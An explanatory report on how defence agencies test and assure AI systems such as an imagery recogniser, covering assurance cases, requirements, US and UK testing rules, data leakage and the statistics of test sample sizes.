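# Justified Confidence in National-Security AI: Testing Systems, Human-AI Teams and the Organisations That Test Them

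## What justified confidence means and how defence AI is tested

Confidence in a system is justified when the evidence behind it is strong enough for how much people depend on the system. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use or plan to use AI to pick out objects in imagery, steer vehicles and aircraft, and help staff analyse reports and draft plans. The people who rely on these systems often have no time to check an output before acting on it, so they need evidence beforehand that they can rely on the system. Most of that evidence comes from test and evaluation.

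The term "justified confidence" comes from software engineering. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the engineering association IEEE jointly publish a standard, 15026-1, on the vocabulary of assurance. The standard, *Systems and software engineering* (2019), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". A claim is a true-or-false statement that a precisely defined property will stay within given limits, with a given allowance for uncertainty, for a given period and under given conditions. "The drone's recognition software works" does not qualify, but "The software will find at least 90 per cent of trucks in daylight images of open farmland over the next six months" comes much closer, and a tester could show it to be false.

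Engineers support a claim about a system with an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is fit for a stated use in stated conditions. The current edition of the international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), keeps the 2019 definition of assurance word for word but now requires the argument in an assurance case to be "sound", which means that its logic holds and all its premises are true.

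### Why the evidence grows with dependence

In both editions, the more people depend on a system, the stronger the grounds for confidence must be. Heavier reliance requires rarer failures, and ruling out rare failures takes a great deal of evidence. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses airliners as a very demanding example. A failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire service life of all aircraft of a type. Together, those aircraft make between 100 million and a billion flights of about ninety minutes each, so the tolerable rate is roughly one failure in a billion flight hours.

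If testers run the software for *n* hours without a failure and know nothing else about it, their best estimate is that it has an even chance of running another *n* hours without one. (This assumes every failure rate was equally likely at the outset. The chance of surviving *m* more hours is then *n*/(*n* + *m*), which is one half when *m* equals *n*.) Testers would therefore need about a billion hours without a failure, or some 115,000 years, to give the software an even chance of lasting another billion. Running a thousand copies side by side would still take more than a century. But a program that sorts photographs for a person to review, and can fail once in a hundred hours without much harm, needs only about a hundred hours of testing without a failure to have an even chance of lasting another hundred.

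Airliners are nonetheless safe, because the people who certify them already know how the designers analysed the hazards and checked the software against its specification. If that work makes them 95 per cent confident that no critical fault remains, then after *n* hours without failure they can expect about 10*n* more. Regulators can also approve a few aircraft for a few months and extend the approval as flying hours accumulate, which Bloomfield and Rushby estimate could reduce the initial testing to around 10,000 hours. Both methods depend on the prior confidence, which requires a near-complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby limit the argument to conventional systems. Developers of machine-learning systems seldom have such an understanding, so they have to rely more on testing, which is not sufficient by itself at high levels of dependence.

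### The Commission's diagnosis

The definition reached defence policy through the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which the US Congress created as an advisory body. In *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a chapter of its 2021 final report, the Commission adopted the standard's wording and posed the question that anyone who fields AI must answer: "how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence?"

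The Commission found that agencies were poorly placed to answer this question. AI systems are often brittle. They do well on familiar inputs and badly near the edge of their competence, which is hard to locate in advance. People and ordinary software have limits too, but there is less science to explain when, how and why AI fails. Users trust machines too much in some settings and too little in others, so they follow wrong outputs or reject right ones. Test methods built for older systems could not provide the assurance required, which left agencies without common measures of trustworthiness. The Commission concluded that "an entirely new type" of testing, evaluation, verification and validation was necessary.

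That last conclusion is somewhat too broad. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Department of the Air Force, endorsed the Commission's call for continuous testing but held that the systems engineering used for earlier aircraft and weapons applies equally to AI and is the right place to start. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that AI that follows rules written by people, such as an expert system or a conventional grammar checker, is "just software" and needs no special test methods. The Commission's case is strongest for machine learning, where a model learns its behaviour from examples.

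### The vocabulary of testing

Testing a system means running it and gathering data, and evaluating it means using those data to judge whether it is fit for use. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification meets the user's need. A recogniser that finds tanks in clear desert images, as its contract requires, passes verification, but it fails validation if the unit receiving it will operate in snow-covered forest. Machine-learning developers also use "validation" in a different sense. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI, defines a validation dataset as the data developers use to check a model's progress and adjust its settings during training. Good results on that dataset are little evidence that the system meets the user's need.

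Military testers also distinguish two kinds of test by purpose. Developmental testing takes place during design and building, to find and fix faults and to check technical performance against the contract. Operational testing puts the system in the hands of ordinary users, in conditions as close to combat as possible, to inform the decision whether to field it. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of the Air Force study, describes how the service has traditionally kept the two separate. An aircraft that fails developmental testing goes back to the designers. If it passes, it moves on to operational testing, and if it fails there, it returns to the developmental stage. It reaches operational units only after passing both.

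Several US bodies share the work:

- The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office) independently oversees the operational testing of weapon systems.
- The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering approves developmental test strategies for some major programmes and advises on others.
- The armed services' operational test agencies plan and carry out the operational tests.
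- The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (the Pentagon AI office) leads AI policy and adoption in the Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, and issues guidance on testing AI.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, evaluates AI models.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology, also in Commerce, works on standards, and NIST has proposed a general one for AI testing that leaves out detailed methods because they are still in flux.

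What counts as enough evidence depends on who needs it. Testers set conditions for releasing a system to the field. Users care more about how it performs in operations and what happens when it degrades than about results from controlled settings. Officials deciding on an AI-enabled weapon want to know its limits, its likely failures and their consequences. David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, whose framework the National Academies recommend, calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it dependably does its job well, dependably avoids doing undesirable things, and will dependably be used correctly by the people it works with. The third condition means that testing must cover those people as well as the system. Tate describes test and evaluation as "the activity that produces the evidence that completes the needed assurance arguments".

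### Why learned systems are harder to test

Programmers write the rules in conventional software, so a tester can find a rule in the code and trace it to a requirement. A machine learning model learns its own procedure as developers show it many examples and correct its wrong outputs. A tester who inspects the model finds only parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and individual parameters generally have no plain meaning. According to the Department of Defense, some image models have hundreds of millions of parameters and some language models have billions. Training is also partly random, so the same data can produce different models on different runs.

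Testers therefore have to examine the data as well as the software. The National Academies committee heard from the autonomous-vehicle safety team at the chipmaker NVIDIA, and it reports two questions to ask of any training set. The first is whether each sample is sound, meaning a valid example of the inputs the model will receive. The second is whether the set is complete, meaning that somebody has identified every sample that could affect safety. The committee found that demonstrating even soundness remains a significant challenge.

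Testers also cannot list every possible input. A greyscale picture only 100 pixels square, with 256 shades per pixel, can take 256<sup>10,000</sup> forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Ordinary programs can also have an enormous number of possible inputs, but testers can often group inputs that the code treats alike and try a few from each group. This works less well for learned models, because a small change in the input can change the output, so a correct answer on one image is poor evidence about a nearly identical one. The Department of Defense accepts that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components, and that results from particular tests are hard to generalise.

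The cause of a learned model's failure is often obscure, which undermines a standard engineering remedy, the backup. If two neural networks each fail once in a thousand cases and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million. But two networks can fail for the same hidden reason, and the National Academies report that no known technique can analyse these shared causes, so engineers cannot simply multiply the two rates. NVIDIA's alternative is to pair a network with rule-based software and have an arbiter choose between them. Engineers can defend the one-in-a-million figure only if they can show that the network and the rule-based software are different enough not to fail together.

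Mathematical proof is of limited help. The Pentagon's guidebook recommends supplementing physical testing with formal methods, which prove mathematically that software has a given property. But NVIDIA's team told the committee that no known formal method can demonstrate that an AI component is correct. The two positions are compatible if proof covers narrow properties, such as that a safety monitor will always keep an aircraft above a minimum height, and testing covers the learned behaviour.

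Learned systems also change after fielding. The committee considered it certain that deployed models will meet conditions absent from their training data. The usual response is to retrain on fresh data, but this produces a new model that the earlier test results don't cover. Development, testing and use therefore become a cycle, and the distinction between developmental and operational testing becomes less clear. The committee found that under the Air Force's existing process, even on generous assumptions about data and infrastructure, testers would certify an AI model and hand it to an operational unit that had neither the trained people nor the equipment to monitor, retrain or recertify it.

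### Three kinds of system

These difficulties affect some systems more than others. An image recogniser, which labels the objects in a picture, is the easiest to score because each test image can carry a correct label. Testers can then count false positives (objects reported that are not there) and false negatives (objects missed). The Pentagon gained early experience of this work through Project Maven, which applied computer vision to surveillance imagery. One developer there built tools that cut the time to evaluate a model from months to hours, but they measured the model's accuracy in isolation. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cautions that technical measures of a component may not correlate directly with operational performance. A recogniser with a high average score may still miss the one type of launcher that matters, or raise so many false alarms that analysts stop looking at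 them.

An autonomous vehicle or aircraft acts on what it perceives, and each action changes what its sensors receive next. A series of individually reasonable moves may end in a collision, even though one wrong label may do no harm. NVIDIA's team described testing road vehicles by replaying recorded sensor data, replaying recordings with artificial objects added, simulating the vehicle and its surroundings together, or driving on tracks or public roads. Simulation can show what would have happened if the vehicle had turned the other way, which a recording cannot, but its results are only as accurate as the simulated world. Rare events take a long time to occur in real driving. The Department of Defense (2025) has a separate guidebook for the developmental testing of autonomous systems.

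A language model that supports analysis or planning produces text, such as a summary of intelligence reports or a set of options for moving supplies. Such a task has many acceptable answers and no answer key, and the model may answer the same request differently the next time. The reader matters more here than with the other two. An analyst who spots an invented detail loses a few minutes, but one who misses a plausible error may carry it into a plan. Official test methods for these models have lagged behind those for image recognisers. The Department of Defense left generative AI, which includes language models, out of its December 2024 manual until test procedures mature, and two months later it deferred the subject to future releases of its developmental-testing guidebook.

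## Deciding what a system must be shown to do

Before testers can gather evidence, somebody has to write down what the evidence must show. A commander usually starts from a need, such as "we collect more drone video than our analysts can watch". To make that need testable, the people buying the system have to agree on who will use it and for what, where it must work, how they will measure success and what result would count as failure.

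In an invented case, an army reconnaissance unit wants software that flags military vehicles in drone imagery for an analyst to confirm or reject. The software must find at least 90 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly flag at most 1 per cent of other objects. These numbers mean little until the unit states its operating conditions.

| Condition | What the unit specifies |
|---|---|
| Use | Drawing an analyst's attention to possible military vehicles; nobody reports a vehicle on the strength of a flag alone |
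| Users | Trained imagery analysts, each watching one drone feed |
| Place and season | Open farmland and villages, without snow |
| Light and weather | Daylight, with no fog or low cloud |
| Camera | The unit's present colour camera, flown low enough for a vehicle to be at least 30 pixels long |
| Military vehicles | Tanks, other armoured vehicles, mobile guns and launchers, and army trucks, at least half visible |
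| Other objects | Anything else between 3 and 15 metres long that could pass for a vehicle, such as cars, tractors, sheds and decoys |
| Opponent | Parks under trees, hangs camouflage nets and sets out decoys |

The unit also needs a counting rule, because the same truck may appear in hundreds of video frames. Here each object counts once per pass of the drone, and it counts as flagged if the software flags it in any frame. The definition of "other objects" matters just as much, because testers could push almost any false-flag rate below 1 per cent by counting every bush and boulder that the software ignored.

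The requirement does not mention AI. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook treats the use of AI as a design choice, which should not be a requirement in its own right. It also recommends early checks on any proposal that relies on machine learning. For the drone unit, these would cover whether enough relevant imagery exists to train and test a model, whether the ground station has the power, cooling and computing capacity to run it, and whether analysts could work with it as the unit intends.

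### Which errors cost most

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is a poor guide when the target is rare. Suppose the drone passes 10,000 objects in a day and 100 of them are military vehicles. Software that flagged nothing would be right about 9,900 of them, making it 99 per cent accurate even though it found no military vehicles. The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing of AI therefore also lists recall, the share of military vehicles that the software finds, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct.

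Software that only just meets the unit's requirement has a recall of 90 per cent, so it finds 90 of the 100 vehicles. It also wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 other objects. The analyst sees 189 flags, of which slightly fewer than half are correct. On a day with only 10 military vehicles among the 10,000 objects, the same software would find 9 and wrongly flag about 100, so about 11 in 12 flags would be wrong. The unit should therefore estimate how common military vehicles will be and check that an analyst has time to deal with the flags.

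Recognisers of this kind usually give each object a score and raise a flag when the score passes a cut-off. A lower cut-off finds more vehicles and raises more false flags. If lowering the cut-off increased recall from 90 to 95 per cent and the false-flag rate from 1 to 3 per cent, the software would find 5 more vehicles on the busy day and raise 198 more false flags. The change is worthwhile only if missing one vehicle harms the unit more than about 40 false flags do. A software developer cannot know whether it does, and the commander may never have made that comparison.

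The Department of Defense suggests that developers train several trial models with different penalties for each kind of error, to map the trade-offs. The point that looks best on the resulting graph may not be best for the mission. The department's guidebook also describes what can happen when nobody weighs the errors. If a contractor is rewarded for the proportion of chemical attacks its detector catches, training will penalise missed attacks heavily and false alarms will increase, possibly until troops can no longer use the detector.

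Even well-chosen measures of a model may not show its effect on the mission. The drone unit wants to report more enemy vehicles, sooner. If the software found the tanks in the open that analysts would have spotted anyway, but missed the launchers under the trees, it could meet both thresholds and contribute very little. Launchers might make up only 5 per cent of the vehicles, so the software could miss every one and still score 95 per cent. Decoys are a small fraction of the other objects, so it could also get every decoy wrong and still score well. The unit should ask for separate results on launchers and decoys.

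It also needs a claim about the mission, for example that analysts with the software correctly report more vehicles within ten minutes of a pass than the same analysts without it. Testing that claim requires measuring how well the analysts and the software perform together, as well as how well the model performs. The Department of Defense's manual similarly requires operational testers to evaluate how often the whole system does its assigned task correctly, how often it does something unintended, how quickly it responds, and whether users can predict its behaviour, including when it leaves the conditions it was built for.

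### Requirements that no test could fail

Buyers often ask for software that detects targets as well as people do. The Department of Defense warns that such comparisons are hard to establish. The requirement could refer to the best human or the average one, and to peak performance, typical performance or the avoidance of bad failures. Human performance also varies widely on the tasks AI is likely to take on, so a supplier free to choose the comparison could meet the requirement by testing its software against tired analysts.

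Current human performance is still the right standard for the drone unit, because it now relies on unaided analysts. Before testing the software, the unit should measure how many vehicles a stated group of its own analysts finds in the same imagery within a fixed time limit. If they find 70 per cent, software that meets a 90 per cent threshold would be a real improvement, but if they find 93 per cent, the software would need some other justification, such as speed or the number of feeds one analyst can cover.

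Official policy produces vague requirements too. The Department of Defense's manual requires every test strategy to demonstrate alignment with five ethical principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The guidebook that followed two months later omits "equitable" and says that measures for the other four are not well established. A separate directive requires that weapons with autonomous functions let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the guidebook recommends restating this requirement as a testable hypothesis.

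At least part of a principle can be turned into a testable requirement. The manual's definition of "governable" includes the ability to disengage a system that misbehaves. The drone unit could require that an analyst can switch off the flags and return to ordinary viewing within five seconds. Nobody could test whether the software is "governable", but a tester with a stopwatch could show that it fails this requirement.

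### Who decides, and when

In the United States, *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets binding rules for the operational testing of systems that the Department of Defense acquires. Manual 5000.101, issued on the same day, adds rules for AI. The 2025 guidebook offers advice on developmental testing. The rules assign duties to different people at each stage.

| Stage | Who acts | What they must do |
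|---|---|---|
| Start of the programme | Programme manager | Set up a test team that includes users, intelligence staff and AI specialists |
| Before the test strategy | Test team | Help to develop the requirements and confirm that they are measurable, testable, justifiable, achievable and relevant to the mission |
| Contract | Programme manager, advised by testers | Secure access to training data, models and technical specifications |
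| Test strategy | Test team | Set out the measures and how they fit the mission, with plans for evaluating people and system together, safety and later monitoring |
| Approval | Operational test office | Approve the strategy and the operational test plans for programmes on its oversight list |
| Operational test | Operational test agency | Carry out the approved plan in full |
| Evaluation | Agency and operational test office | Analyse the data separately |

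The oversight list covers the largest programmes and others that the operational test office selects, for example because Congress is closely interested in them or they provide a critical combat capability. Programmes on the list normally submit their final plans at least 30 days ahead, and operational testing cannot start until the office approves them. The drone unit's software might well be too small a purchase to be on the list. If so, the manual would still apply, but no central office would have to approve the figures of 90 and 1 per cent.

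Approval in advance matters because people are tempted to adjust a threshold once they know the score. Suppose the test includes 500 military vehicles and the software finds 430, or 86 per cent. Somebody then points out that 30 of the vehicles stood under trees and were arguably less than half visible. The software found only 5 of those. Without them the result is 425 out of 470, just over 90 per cent, and the software passes. The exclusion may be reasonable, but nobody would have looked for it if the software had scored 92 per cent. The unit can prevent this by having people label which vehicles are at least half visible before the software runs.

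The Department of Defense's instruction restricts such changes once a test has begun. Testers may not depart from the approved plan without consulting the commander of the test agency, and for programmes on the oversight list, the operational test office must also agree. The test lead records and signs every revision. If the office's on-site representatives cannot be reached in time, the lead may make the change and inform the office as soon as possible. A test that loses required data is incomplete unless the office waives the requirement.

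Thresholds can also be set too early. The Department of Defense warns in its guidebook that fixing evaluation criteria prematurely, in a request for proposals, can obstruct the repeated building and testing that machine learning needs. The drone unit can revise its thresholds during development, as it learns what is feasible and what analysts can cope with, provided that it records its reasons and stops before anyone runs the software on the final test images. The unit must separately calculate how many images that test needs, because a score of exactly 90 per cent on a small sample would prove little.

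### Whether the American rules still stand

All three documents appear to be current. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, has entries as late as July 2026 and shows no amendments to Manual 5000.101. The Defense Acquisition University, which trains the department's buyers, keeps a *Policies and Guides Change Log* that runs to April 2026 and shows no newer version of the instruction or the guidebook. For AI testing, the instruction cites a Manual 5000.97, which is not on the official list. The department published the AI manual as 5000.101 instead.

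Instruction 5000.89 still governs developmental testing, because Instruction 5000.98 replaced only its parts on operational and live-fire testing (live-fire tests examine how well a system survives attack and how much damage its weapons do). The guidebook refers to a planned instruction for developmental testing, but the Department of War's *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026), on cyber testing, still took its authority from 5000.89 in February 2026. The guidebook's chapter on requirements follows JCIDS, an approval process the department replaced in January 2026, but its advice on testable wording does not depend on that process.

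On paper, then, testers take part from the start. GAO, Congress's audit office, still wants the department to revise its policies to require that testers be involved in acquisition strategies and that users give continuing input. The department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

### Britain's JSP 936

The UK Ministry of Defence put its rules into a single directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. JSP 936 starts from five ethical principles (human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability) and covers an AI system from planning to use, whereas the American documents divide the subject by type of testing. Defence organisations appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for how they apply the principles.

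A British drone unit would therefore have to explain early on why it wants the software and whom the software might harm, and it would answer to a senior officer in its own part of defence. An American programme on the oversight list answers to an office outside the service that wants the system. This outside review is a stronger check on whether the thresholds are demanding enough, but only for programmes on the list. Neither country's rules set the thresholds, so the people closest to the mission have to propose and defend them.

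### Building an assurance case

They can set out that defence in an assurance case. It should contain a claim, evidence, an argument connecting the two, and rebuttals, which are reasons the claim might be false even though the evidence is genuine. The author starts with one overall claim and divides it into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. The author then looks for rebuttals and answers each with more evidence, a narrower claim or an admission of the remaining doubt.

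The drone unit's overall claim might be that its analysts can rely on the software to flag military vehicles in the stated conditions for six months, as long as nobody changes the software or the camera. The argument is that this holds if the software meets its thresholds, the analysts use the flags well and the unit notices when conditions fall outside the stated limits.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Rebuttal | Possible answer |
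|---|---|---|---|
| The software finds at least 90 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags at most 1 per cent of other objects | A test on images that the developer has never seen, drawn from the full range of operating conditions | All the images come from one training area, where crews park in the open | Add images from elsewhere, or limit the claim to that kind of terrain |
| Analysts reject wrong flags and still notice vehicles that the software misses | A trial with the unit's own analysts at their normal workload | Analysts stop searching the parts of the picture without flags | Compare them with analysts working without the software |
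| The unit notices when conditions fall outside the limits | Drills with fog, snow and a substitute camera | Conditions worsen gradually during a flight and nobody reacts | Have the drone's operator check visibility at set intervals |

In its guidebook, the Department of Defense expects assurance cases to be part of the basis for the safety documents that testers need before ordinary service personnel can take part in an operational test. Assurance cases can also help testers decide which failures to look for.

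A case can have all these elements and still mislead. An RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer and the air force's project team had completed a safety case (an assurance case about safety) for the aircraft type the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people preparing the case had widely assumed the aircraft was already safe because the type had flown for some 30 years. They were documenting a conclusion they already held, which is confirmation bias. The case missed the danger that leaking fuel could reach a hot air duct, the probable cause of the fire.

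Rebuttals offer some protection if the people who write them have no stake in the answer. Bloomfield and Rushby call them defeaters, and recommend keeping them in the case with the reasons for dismissing them, so that a later reviewer can disagree. But a reviewer who checks only the listed claims may never think of a hazard that none of them covers. The drone unit's table, for example, omits the possibility that a neighbouring artillery unit receives the same video, with the flags displayed, and treats each flag as a confirmed sighting. All three claims in the table could be true while this happened, and no test of the software would reveal it. The drone unit would find out by tracing where the video goes and asking the people who receive it what they think a flag means.

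## Choosing test data and the number of trials

To support the first claim in its assurance case, the drone unit needs images that represent its operating conditions and that the developer has never used. It also needs enough different images, because a high score on a small or repetitive sample may be luck.

### Building a test set and keeping it sealed

Before training begins, developers usually set aside part of their data for testing. The Department of Defense gives 10 to 30 per cent as the typical share, which can be divided into one set for the developer and one or more independent sets for outside testers. The share matters less than where the data came from, because if a developer filmed everything over one training area, any 20 per cent of the footage will show only that area.

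The unit would do better to record new flights, planned from its own list of operating conditions. If it films objects in roughly the proportions that analysts see, the score will estimate average performance, but the test will include few launchers and decoys. The unit should therefore film enough extra launchers and decoys to measure performance on them separately, and give each one less weight when calculating the average.

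Someone also has to label every object. Analysts who label from the video alone will overlook some camouflaged launchers, and the test won't penalise software that misses the same ones. Satellite-positioning trackers on the vehicles would give the unit a record of their locations that doesn't depend on what analysts can see.

An outside tester should hold the test images and labels, run the software, and give the developer only a score, and do so only a few times. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions, each of which would find 88 per cent of vehicles in the long run. If the versions' errors were unrelated, the best one would score about 92 per cent on a test of 200 vehicles by luck alone, and the developer would naturally choose it. The Department of Defense expects testers to insist on approving any data reserved for independent tests, and recommends that they also help divide the data.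 As of February 2025, it had issued no official guidance on how to check and approve such data.

### How leakage inflates scores

A sealed test set can still mislead if the training data contain very similar images. Leakage occurs when information from the test set reaches the model during training, so that the model can score well by memorising. Leakage is common in research. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list last updated in May 2024, includes 41 papers from 30 fields that together found such errors in 648 papers.

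Some leaked test images are exact copies of training images. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) reports that 66 of the 103 test images in one release of a collection of mountain-search photographs were such copies. Copies can greatly raise a model's score. *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* (2023) reports that a model for outlining objects in overhead images had an average precision of 79.7 on test images it had seen in training and 65.4 on the rest. Average precision combines how many objects a model finds with how many of its detections are right. The model's published score on the whole test set was close to the higher figure.

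Near-copies are harder to spot, and drone video contains many of them. Consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so if a developer divides the frames at random, frames recorded a fraction of a second apart end up in both the training set and the test set. Venkat and Anjali tested a small detector on thermal drone images in which every recording block had frames in both published sets. It found 32.7 per cent of people with that split, but only 12.3 per cent when they kept each block entirely in one set. The gap is large but only a rough measure of leakage, because they inferred the blocks from frame numbers and had chosen one of the detector's settings using some of the held-out images.

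Patil, Jain and Krishnan (2026), in *Beyond the Performance Illusion*, propose a way to divide such data. They keep all the frames of a video sequence together. A separate vision model converts the images into lists of numbers, which a program compares to find sequences that show similar scenes. The program keeps these sequences together too, and distributes the resulting groups so that each part of the data has a similar mix of objects. On a well-known set of drone images, this method removed 98.5 per cent of the near-duplicates that a random split had left on both sides.

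How much to hold out depends on the claim. If the drone unit will always patrol the same valley, new flights over that valley are a fair test. If it may deploy anywhere with open farmland, the test should use places that do not appear in the training data.

Even without duplicate pictures, a model can learn the background instead of the vehicle. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reviews what researchers have found in MSTAR, a set of radar images of military vehicles that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the research agency DARPA released in the late 1990s. One group trained a network on the background alone, and it still picked the right vehicle type out of ten more than 40 per cent of the time. Another group removed the background from the test images, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 98 per cent to 33 per cent. The drone unit can guard against this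 by filming every type of vehicle in every place, and by filming the same places empty.

### Covering combinations of conditions

Software may cope with nets in an open field and with low sun in a village, but still fail when nets and low sun occur together. Testers therefore have to vary conditions together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Four conditions with three values each give 81 combinations, and a fifth such condition raises the total to 243.

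A designed experiment selects a few combinations that are still informative. The plan below has nine flights, one for each cell, and each films every type of vehicle.

| Ground | Morning | Midday | Late afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open field | No camouflage, spring | Nets, summer | Cut branches, autumn |
| Village | Nets, autumn | Cut branches, spring | No camouflage, summer |
| Tree line | Cut branches, summer | No camouflage, autumn | Nets, spring |

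Every value of each condition appears with every value of the others exactly once. Nets, for example, appear on each kind of ground, at each time of day and in each season. This also lets the unit separate the effects of the conditions. If it had filmed all its nets in villages, it could not tell whether a low score came from the nets or the villages.

Combinatorial coverage measures how thorough such a plan is. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the number of combinations of *t* values that appear in a dataset, divided by the number that could validly occur. The nine flights contain all 54 pairs of values that the four conditions allow, so coverage of pairs is 100 per cent. They contain only 36 of the 108 possible triples, so coverage of triples is 33 per cent. For example, no flight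 films nets in a village in the late afternoon. Testers of ordinary software often accept such gaps because interactions among a few components cause nearly all failures, but it is less certain that learned models fail in the same way.

The same idea can be used to compare two datasets. Cody and colleagues calculate the share of combinations in the test data that are missing from the training data. A share of 0 means the training data covered every combination in the test data, and 1 means they covered none. They trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. When the digits were rotated by 45 degrees, the network correctly classified 49 per cent of images whose pairs of values had all appeared in training, and 18 per cent of images with at least one new pair.

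Coverage can also help predict where a model will work. In the talk *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024) describe a model that learned to recognise aircraft in overhead images of southern California and did worse on images of the north. A model trained on the north did not do worse on the south. The northern images contained 98 per cent of the combinations in the southern images, whereas the southern images contained only 88 per cent of those in the northern images.

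These measures depend on someone listing the right conditions. In the experiment with digits, coverage had no relation to accuracy until Cody and colleagues added a factor that changed when the digits were rotated. If nobody on the drone unit's test team thinks of dust on the lens, the plan can reach 100 per cent coverage without any images taken through a dusty lens. In a pilot study, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) also found that adding data did not necessarily remove the effects of an uneven mix of combinations.

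### Why a good score can mean few real flags

Precision is the share of flagged objects that are military vehicles. It depends on the detection rate *d* (also called recall), the false alarm rate *f* (the share of other objects that the software flags) and the base rate *p* (the share of all objects that are military vehicles), and equals *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). If 1 object in 1,000 is a military vehicle, software with a detection rate of 95 per cent and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent has a precision of only about 8.7 per cent.

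Test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of vehicles than the field does, because otherwise testers would have to film 200,000 objects to get 200 vehicles. On a test set that is half military vehicles, the same software would have a precision of 99 per cent. The unit should therefore take the detection and false alarm rates from the test, estimate the base rate from its own patrols, and calculate the precision that analysts will see. If 1 object in 1,000 is a vehicle, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent for half the flags to be real.

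The false alarm rate may also rise in a new place. Venkat and Anjali trained a standard detector and set its cut-off to produce a chosen number of false alarms at one location. Without further adjustment, it produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many at new locations. If the drone unit's rate tripled to 3 per cent, precision would drop from 8.7 to about 3 per cent.

### How much a score can vary by chance

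Suppose the software is required to find 90 per cent of military vehicles, and in the test it finds 190 of 200, or 95 per cent. Another 200 vehicles would probably give a slightly different score. A confidence interval gives the range of true detection rates that are reasonably consistent with the result. If testers calculated 95 per cent intervals for many tests, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the true rate.

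The Wilson interval works well for proportions, especially those near 0 or 100 per cent. It contains every true rate *p* for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of *p*, where the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) and *n* is the number of vehicles. For 190 out of 200, it runs from about 91.0 to 97.3 per cent, which is entirely above 90 per cent, so the software appears to pass.

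That calculation assumes that each vehicle is a separate piece of evidence. Suppose the 200 vehicles came from 20 flights with 10 vehicles each. The vehicles on one flight share the same light, ground and camera settings, so if the software misses one it is more likely to miss the others. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, which is 0 if the results within a flight are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With *m* vehicles per flight and a correlation of *r*, the effective sample is the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. If *r* is 0.3, the divisor is 3.7 and the 200 vehicles provide about as much evidence as 54 independent ones. The interval widens to about 86 to 98 per cent, so the unit can no longer claim 90 per cent.

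More flights help much more than more vehicles on each flight, as these figures for a correlation of 0.3 show.

| Flights | Vehicles per flight | Total vehicles | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 54 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 65 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 91 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |

If the software again found 95 per cent of the vehicles, the unit would need 52 flights of 10 vehicles to put the whole interval above 90 per cent. But software with a true rate of 95 per cent would still fail about half the time, because about half its scores would fall below 95. To give it a four-in-five chance of passing, the unit needs nearly 90 flights, or ten rounds of the nine-flight plan. Testers should do this calculation, called a power analysis, before they book the aircraft.

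The unit can estimate the correlation from a few trial flights, or avoid the formula by resampling. A program draws 20 flights at random from the 20 it has, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. It does this thousands of times and takes the range containing the middle 95 per cent of the results. Venkat and Anjali resampled whole recording blocks or locations instead of single frames. In their mountain-search data, one location held 1,312 of the 3,091 people, so treating each person as independent would have made the results look far more certain than they were.

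Results for small groups are even less certain. If 5 per cent of the 200 vehicles are launchers, the test contains 10 of them. Software that found all 10 could still have a true detection rate for launchers as low as 72 per cent, even if the 10 were independent.

### Ruling out rare failures

Some failures are serious enough that the unit wants to see none. Suppose the software could freeze in flight and leave old flags on the screen, and the unit wants to be 95 per cent confident that this happens on fewer than 1 flight in 100. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of *n* flights without a freeze would be (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance must be 5 per cent or less when *p* is 1 per cent. Solving 0.99<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05 gives *n* ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.99, which is 298.1, so the unit needs 299 flights without a freeze.

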